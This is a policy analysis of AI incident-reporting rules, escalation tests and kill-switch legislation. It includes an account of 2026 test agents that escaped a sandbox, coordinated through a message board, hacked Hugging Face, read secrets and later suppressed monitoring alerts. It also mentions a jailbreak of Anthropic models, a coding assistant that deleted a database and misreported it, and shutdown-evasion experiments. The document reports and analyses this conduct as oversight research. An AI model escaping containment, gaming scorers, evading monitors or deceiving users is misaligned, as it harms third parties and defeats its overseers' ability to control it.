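The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

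The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is much broader than the Safety Report's definition because it includes cases where regaining control could be easy. Signatories must plan for loss of control even if they think it unlikely, and must also consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

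Loss of control has no reporting deadline of its own, however. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain violations of fundamental rights.

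The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A power cut must be reported sooner than a death, probably because a power cut may still be spreading and other people can help stop it.

The two-day deadline depends on whether a disruption is irreversible, which engineers may not know two days into a blackout. The law firm Freshfields notes that the AI Act also sets no threshold for a "serious" disruption. The Commission has offered examples in draft guidance for high-risk AI systems, such as an imminent threat to life. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* suggests agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for such legal tests. For a blackout, this could be a certain number of homes still without power after 12 hours.

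| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary way of complying with a law |
| Meaning of loss of control | Not defined | Inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Is an escape reportable if nobody is hurt? | Only if the model deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk, or if a catastrophic risk came true, such as damage above $1 billion | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its weights |
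| Shortest deadline | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Other deadlines | 15 days | Five, ten or 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in urgent cases | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

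The Code also requires a company's initial report to include what the company has done about the incident and what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do. Responders could use this information immediately. The Code says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which might reassure a nervous company, but it doesn't guarantee immunity.

### When harm is the signal

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has copied itself to rented computers. Nobody is hurt until 20 March, when the copies disrupt a hospital's systems and a patient dies. The developer learns of the death the same day, and the copies still threaten other patients.

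Under the EU Code, the developer should have told the AI Office by 6 March. Under SB 53, the escape alone was not a critical safety incident, so the developer had no duty to report it until the patient died. It then had until 21 March to warn an appropriate authority, 15 days after the European deadline. The 24-hour rule didn't apply before the death because it covers only critical safety incidents. If the model had also deceived the developer's monitoring in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, California's deadline would have been 16 March.

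In practice, the death might not have triggered a report either. The hospital would know that a patient had died but not that an AI model was responsible, while the developer would know that the model had escaped but not that the patient had died. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe this as a general weakness of rules that require confirmed harm. They argue for acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects.

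The EU rules may have a similar weakness. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as death or disrupted infrastructure. The Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a company's lawyers could argue that a harmless escape isn't a serious incident. The argument looks weak, since the Code explicitly mentions models copying out their own weights, but resolving it could easily take up the five days.

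### When behaviour is the signal

Rules can avoid waiting for harm by looking for suspicious behaviour instead. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed seven warning indicators for loss of control in its February 2026 paper:

- **Scheming:** a system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable users or influences the people supervising it.
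- **Deception:** it systematically causes people to believe false things.
- **Self-preservation:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or computing power it wasn't given.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it pursues a goal that produced good results in training but causes harm in new situations.
- **Drift:** its behaviour gradually becomes less safe while people are using it.

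According to the paper, all seven have appeared in experiments, research or everyday use. The evidence for deception includes a case outside the laboratory, in which the coding assistant that deleted a company's database also created more than 4,000 fake user records, then wrongly told people they couldn't restore the data. Much of the evidence for self-preservation comes from experiments, including some in which models got around shutdown mechanisms. The most extreme form of drift, in which a system redesigns itself to become more capable, appears in the paper only as a future scenario.

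The paper also says that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. This is compatible with having seen all seven indicators, because a model can lie to its user and still be easy to switch off. The indicators are good reasons to investigate, but most would be poor triggers for an emergency. For example, one of the paper's cases of goal misgeneralisation is a chatbot that learns to agree with its users because they rate agreement more highly. A government that treated this as an emergency would be declaring emergencies constantly.

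Even a reliable detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a hypothetical company's AI agents carry out 10 million harmless tasks a day, and a monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them. That produces 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a month. If there is also one real escape attempt a month, at most about one alarm in 3,000 is real. The company therefore has to investigate alarms before reporting them, which takes time and lets the company decide what to tell the government.

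A failed attempt to stop the model might be a better trigger for declaring an emergency. If copies are still running an hour after the developer tried to shut the model down, officials could declare one without waiting for an injury or working out the model's goals. Ordinary software faults would rarely meet this test. Its main weakness is that nobody tries to shut down copies they don't know about, so governments would still need reports of suspicious behaviour.

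### The developer holds the evidence

Most of these rules rely on the developer to notice an incident and report it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", because the companies that can see most dangers first also have the least incentive to report them. Under SB 53's rule on deception, for example, the developer has the records of what the model did and also makes the first judgement about whether the deception raised the risk of catastrophe.

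Both sets of rules partly address this. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or the federal government. The Code asks companies to tell users and other outsiders about any channels for direct reporting, and to keep track of relevant information before an incident, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten. These provisions should help, but employees can report only what someone at the company has noticed.

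Reports of near misses would probably help more. Suppose a model tries to copy its weights to an outside computer and a firewall blocks the last step. Other companies urgently need to know about the attempt, and the developer has less reason to hide it because nothing has gone badly wrong. Aviation investigators study near misses without assigning blame, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries for similar lessons. But Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. The EU Code mostly uses information about near misses as background to reports on actual incidents.

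### When to involve other governments

In September 2024, scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, issued a statement after a meeting in Venice. They warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and called on governments to agree on emergency preparations regardless of how soon advanced AI arrived. They wanted an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and promote a minimum set of measures, including "tripwires" that would show when a system had become too dangerous. They left the details of the tripwires to later work.

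Gomez and colleagues have since proposed a test with eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. They then escalate immediately if a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights have escaped, or its developer has lost control of it. Otherwise, they consider whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, and whether it can be reversed. Finally, they check for near misses that could affect other developers or countries.

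The immediate triggers follow a rule from public health. World Health Organization regulations require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people it kills. The comparison supports acting before harm occurs, but doctors can confirm smallpox with a laboratory test, and there is no such test for loss of control.

The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents:

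| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (coordinate internationally) | Cyber-espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert (share information or offer support) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public attack on a programmer |
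| Discard (no international response) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

In the only loss-of-control case, an AI coding agent researched and publicly criticised a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. An alert seems about right, since the harm was small but other people's agents might do the same. The immediate trigger would be hard to apply to such a case. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, so it was unclear whose control, if anyone's, had failed.

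Excluding military systems is a more serious problem. If a country lost control of an AI system that operated weapons, the incident could fail the test at the second step, even though neighbouring countries would urgently want to know about it. Governments may refuse to sign anything that covers their armed forces, but they could still agree to warn one another about a military system that nobody controls.

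The trial doesn't show how often the test gives the right answer, because the team that designed the criteria also judged the results, and there was no independent list of correct answers. The deepfake and psychological harm cases also show how much the test depends on judgement. Neither reached the required severity of 4 out of 5 in any single category of harm, and both passed only when the researchers considered many small harms together. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently, and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

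### Whether to wait for a crisis

Even a good test is useful only if governments are willing to use it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that binding international cooperation on AI is currently close to impossible. The United States has little reason to restrict its own companies, and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential models. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, for example, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks.

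They don't want a crisis and warn that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". They propose preparing the tools beforehand. Diplomats would draft agreements in sections that governments could adopt quickly, including red lines for unacceptable risks. National AI safety institutes would get formal powers and money for responding to a crisis. Governments would also decide which conditions trigger emergency decision-making, subject to democratic accountability, and would set up private channels to one another.

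The historical argument is plausible but somewhat one-sided, because crises that produced lasting agreements are easier to remember than crises that produced nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues do include Covid-19 as a cautionary tale. Some progress also seems possible without a disaster. California and the EU wrote their reporting rules before any AI catastrophe, and California's SB 53 passed the state senate 37 to 0. Those rules are not international treaties. The planned channel between China and the United States is international, but the two governments agreed on it two months after the July break-in, which a defender of the theory could count as a small crisis.

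Rules made after a crisis tend to address that kind of crisis, just as the American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s focused on terrorism. If the first major AI disaster is a cyberattack by criminals, politicians might restrict who can use powerful models but neglect the risk of models escaping from their developers. Drafting rules in advance reduces this danger if the drafts cover several kinds of crisis and the drafters have time to hear objections. It also gives the drafters considerable influence. AI companies are already planning how to shape the laws that follow a catastrophe, so governments that don't prepare their own drafts may end up using the companies' versions.

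Emergency rules could also expire after a year unless legislators renewed them. Legislators would then have to reconsider the rules once investigators knew what had happened, and governments might be more willing to adopt rules that expire. An expiry date wouldn't help if the first crisis were an irreversible loss of control, so the most important triggers and powers need to exist before a crisis.

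## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a serious public test of rules for escalating AI incidents. Hugging Face stopped the attack after about two and a half days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into practice software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see what they could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they all used the same server to get software.

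Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use the shared server to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with stronger safeguards.

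METR, which evaluates AI models, led an independent investigation with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

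OpenAI (2026) first thought the agents were trying to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The agents had found a way to generate the hidden codes within hours, but they wrote to one another that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

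Some agents wrote that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that recognised it shouldn't attack Hugging Face and paused. That agent went ahead after a different one posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

The investigation had important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact anything not already public, though they reported that no unmarked redaction affected their conclusions. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's own response was outside their remit, so most of what the public knows about who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

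### From the first message to disclosure

These dates come mainly from the two companies' published accounts:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known request to other agents on the shared server |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
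| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI discovers that someone has taken control of it, and begins to rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
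| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and it begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and code, and obtained passwords to several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

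### Who noticed, and who could act

An OpenAI team saw some of the warning signs in late May, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, connected several suspicious signals. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests that its first response was slower than it wanted.

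Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident. This seems a good candidate for a no-regret measure, since the model would be just as useful against human hackers.

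OpenAI missed several opportunities to stop the agents earlier. The server crashed late on 4 July, and OpenAI began investigating the next day. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although one OpenAI team had seen messages in May and responders had found the board in June. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and let the tests resume two days later. The fixes made the server safer but didn't address the agents' tendency to look for new flaws.

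OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It has since promised to define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it, so the plan was probably unclear on these points. OpenAI explained that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security. An engineer who sees test agents leaving each other notes could easily assume that another team will handle it.

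Stopping the agents also took time. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert at 12:03 UTC and began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took further control of OpenAI's research computers. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but it found another six days later.

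Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containing an incident and removing its cause. Hugging Face could contain the attack by closing off its own systems, but it couldn't stop the agents and didn't know who was running them. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but didn't know it needed to, so they remained active inside OpenAI for another six days. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises had worried about identifying the attacker, which in this case took a week after the containment. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had stolen some of them.

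### What the authorities heard

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's published accounts don't name those authorities or give dates.

KQED concluded that California's SB 53 didn't require a report because nobody was hurt and the law excludes this kind of test. This is probably right, though the exclusion is open to dispute. The only rule that might have applied covers models that deceive their developers. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. If the European Union's code of practice covered models in an internal test, a five-day deadline counted from 20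 July would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI doesn't mention a report to California's emergency office or the EU's AI Office in its accounts.

OpenAI disclosed the incident within two days of the alert, well before California's 15-day deadline. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the company would have faced much less pressure to disclose anything. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases they have not disclosed.

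Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out about the break-in. OpenAI credits its own alert on 19 July. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. The accounts are compatible because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and the link to Hugging Face emerged the next day.

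The companies' accounts don't describe any government role in stopping the attack. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency. One member, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, said the company had "badly managed a security test". On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. The break-in also prompted a bill in Congress on emergency shutdowns.

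### Whether it was a loss of control

The break-in met at most half of the Safety Report's strict definition. For part of July the agents were arguably outside anyone's control, since nobody was directing them or knew everything they were doing. But regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI ended the tests and locked away the research model. Regaining control would have been much harder if an agent had copied the model's weights to an outside computer, but OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe any agent doing so.

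The agents had unauthorised internet access on and off for almost eight weeks, much longer than the attack lasted. Neither company has published the total cost of recovery. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and bring in outside specialists. OpenAI rebuilt part of its research network and temporarily stopped one kind of training for its next models. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI called the cost significant, but much of it went on preventing another incident rather than regaining control of these agents. Nothing published suggests damage close to $1.4 billion, so the break-in would probably be a Deviation on Apollo's scale.

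The break-in could count as a loss of control under the EU code's looser definition, which depends on whether people can "reliably" control a model. OpenAI had the technical ability to stop the agents throughout, but it is hard to call that ability reliable when the company didn't know there was anything to shut down.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert. It estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

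The 30-minute rule sets an escalation threshold and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, responders established that the suspicious activity was real, but the test continued. The new rule would have called for a pause, but only if the system had classed the alert as one of the most severe. The rule therefore depends heavily on how alerts are classified, and OpenAI is still working on the wider set of severity levels.

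The monitors may also fail. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An automatic shutdown won't help if the agent can suppress the alert that triggers it.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

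The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks and the messages between agents.

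The agents used previously unknown software flaws, so OpenAI could hardly have predicted their exact route. It had much more reason to expect an escape attempt, particularly after the server crashed. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED about working there on the problem of models hacking through the systems around them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

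OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that California was singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support its claim that the problem is widespread. But that claim is a weak defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every company had identified. The court has not yet ruled on any of these points.

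### A warning shot or a bounded failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On this reading, the break-in shows that planning is urgent. Agents with a trivial goal got past the controls of two technology companies, and the developer didn't connect the signs for weeks. OpenAI expects other models, including some that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon. The users of those models may not have a security team that can stop the models.

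The other reading is that ordinary security practice contained a limited failure. Hugging Face detected the intruders, cut off their access, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines, much as it would have after an attack by people. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The security industry also learned from the attack quickly, whereas the lessons of Exercise Cygnus stayed secret for years. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed.

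The second reading fits Hugging Face's side of the incident well, but not OpenAI's, where people following ordinary security practice found the problem and then let the tests continue. The evidence for urgency is therefore strongest for ordinary preparations, such as deciding who can stop a test and making sure that one team's warning reaches another. These would have been useful even if the agents had never left OpenAI's network. The break-in is much weaker evidence for preparing a national shutdown, because the people involved didn't need one.

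### What one contained incident says about an uncontainable one

Both optimists and pessimists would have expected people to contain this escape, so the outcome does little to settle their disagreement about whether people will contain the next one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an optimist thinks 99.9% of escapes can be contained and a pessimist thinks 90% can. Before the break-in, a minister considers them equally likely to be right. Since successful containment fits both predictions, the minister should now put the chance that the optimist is right at only about 53%. Ten successes in a row would raise it to 74%, if the escapes were independent and equally difficult to contain.

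That condition probably won't hold for AI. Companies keep building more capable models, so success against one generation is weaker evidence of success against the next. Tanker shipping in Alaska had a milder version of this problem, because its long safe record may have made people less careful before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

The break-in is much stronger evidence about whether agents will escape than about whether an escape can be contained. It shows that testing in a sandbox doesn't make escape practically impossible. But an uncontainable incident would also require a system that could keep running after its developer tried to stop it. These agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. The incident didn't test how a system without those weaknesses would behave, or whether anyone could stop it.

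OpenAI could get better evidence about its readiness by hiding a harmless program in its research network, without warning the on-call staff, and timing how long they take to find it and shut down every copy.

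## Emergency shutdown powers in the United States

A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government used an export control law to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline worldwide, three days after their release. Officials were worried about people misusing the models, not about losing control of them, but the episode is still the best evidence so far of what happens when a government shuts down a widely used AI model.

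### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order applied by nationality rather than location. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

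The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the flaws were minor and already known.

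Anthropic then worked with the government for two weeks. On 26 June, officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

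Anthropic also reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, the shutdown gave very little protection, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but others could check it by running the same test.

Nobody has published a figure for the shutdown's total cost. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the order allowed no transition period and hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. One customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability. The damage would probably have been much worse if Anthropic had also been forced to switch off its older models, because customers would have had nothing to fall back on.

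### A power without a standard

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose them on a company immediately by sending it a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chip technology to China, but that the Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth.

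Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible, but thinks it depends on what the government was trying to control. If the target was the model's weights, the order fits the law well but achieves little. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so the restriction would affect only foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. If the target was dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, a complete ban makes sense only if Anthropic's filters don't work, which the two sides disputed. If it was any use of the model, the law may not apply. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

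Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the letter was "standardless". No published rule set out how dangerous a jailbreak had to be before the government could act, or what a company had to do to get its model back. Other developers therefore couldn't tell whether they might be next. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch AI models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a process.

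The government could reply that it had a credible warning about a cyberweapon and couldn't wait for Congress. That is a reasonable defence of acting once but a poor reason to leave the law unchanged. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, made the same point, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure".

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

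The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others, for example through a website, and it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Systems that people use only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes are exempt. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, so coverage could change substantially without a new law.

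Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

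- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It causes a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

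Only the second requires any harm. This avoids the delay in California's reporting law, which mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. But the bill's definition of loss of control is far broader than the Safety Report's, because it doesn't require that control be hard to regain. The bill's examples are serious, such as a model that gets hold of its own weights or disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, but they don't limit the definition. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If that counts, covered incidents happen every day, and the only real limit on the secretary is the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

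The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence first, but doesn't need their agreement. An order has no time limit. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and must get an answer within five days, after which silence counts as a refusal. It can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking the secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The secretary must report each order to Congress, also without a deadline. (The British amendment on data centres set one of seven days.)

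Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the maximum, a company that earned $500 million a year would lose about two weeks' revenue for each day it refused, while one that earned $50 billion would lose about three and a half hours' revenue. For the largest companies, the government's ability to ask a court to enforce the order is probably a more serious threat than the penalty.

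### One incident under the Act

Suppose Congress has passed the Act and Homeland Security has written the rules. A company sells AI agents built on a model that cost $300 million to train and earned $2 billion last year. Forty electricity companies use the agents to schedule repairs, and 3,000 hospitals use the same model to write patients' notes.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The company's engineers discover that agents at the electricity companies have been switching off the tool that records their actions, apparently because it slowed them down |
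| 10 May | The company reports this to Homeland Security, eight days before the 15-day deadline |
| 11 May | After consulting the other two officials, the secretary orders the company to suspend the electricity companies' accounts. The company saves the model's weights and records, tells its customers and confirms that it has obeyed |
| 13 May | Last day to ask the secretary to reconsider. The company does so |
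| 18 May | Last day for the secretary to answer |
| 10 July | Last day to go to the appeals court |

Nobody has been hurt, but the agents have subverted a monitoring mechanism, which is one of the bill's examples of loss of control. The secretary can therefore act before a blackout, and the hospitals keep their service.

The timetable is less impressive. Agents that nobody could monitor properly might have kept working for electricity companies for eight days after the discovery without the company missing a deadline. An emergency power isn't much use if the official who holds it learns of the emergency two weeks late. Congress could easily copy California's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers. The company could also install a circuit-breaker that pauses any agent within seconds if its records stop arriving.

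The outcome also depends heavily on the secretary's judgement. A more nervous secretary might have shut down the whole model, including the hospitals' service. The company could have argued in court that this was disproportionate, but the hospitals would have had to manage without the model while the court considered the case.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise a member would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking member. Policymakers have proposed other kill switches, including one in an executive order that California's governor issued in September.

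### Who pulls the switch, and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who decides and gives a fair idea of what an order could shut off, from one account to the whole system. The objection is strongest on when a shutdown would be justified, because the definition of loss of control is so broad.

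The bill's triggers are also too narrow in places, and probably wouldn't have covered either of the two events its sponsors cite in its favour. They exclude anything that happens during structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began during such testing. The June jailbreak probably wouldn't have qualified because it involved a person tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack, which is misuse rather than the model pursuing a goal of its own.

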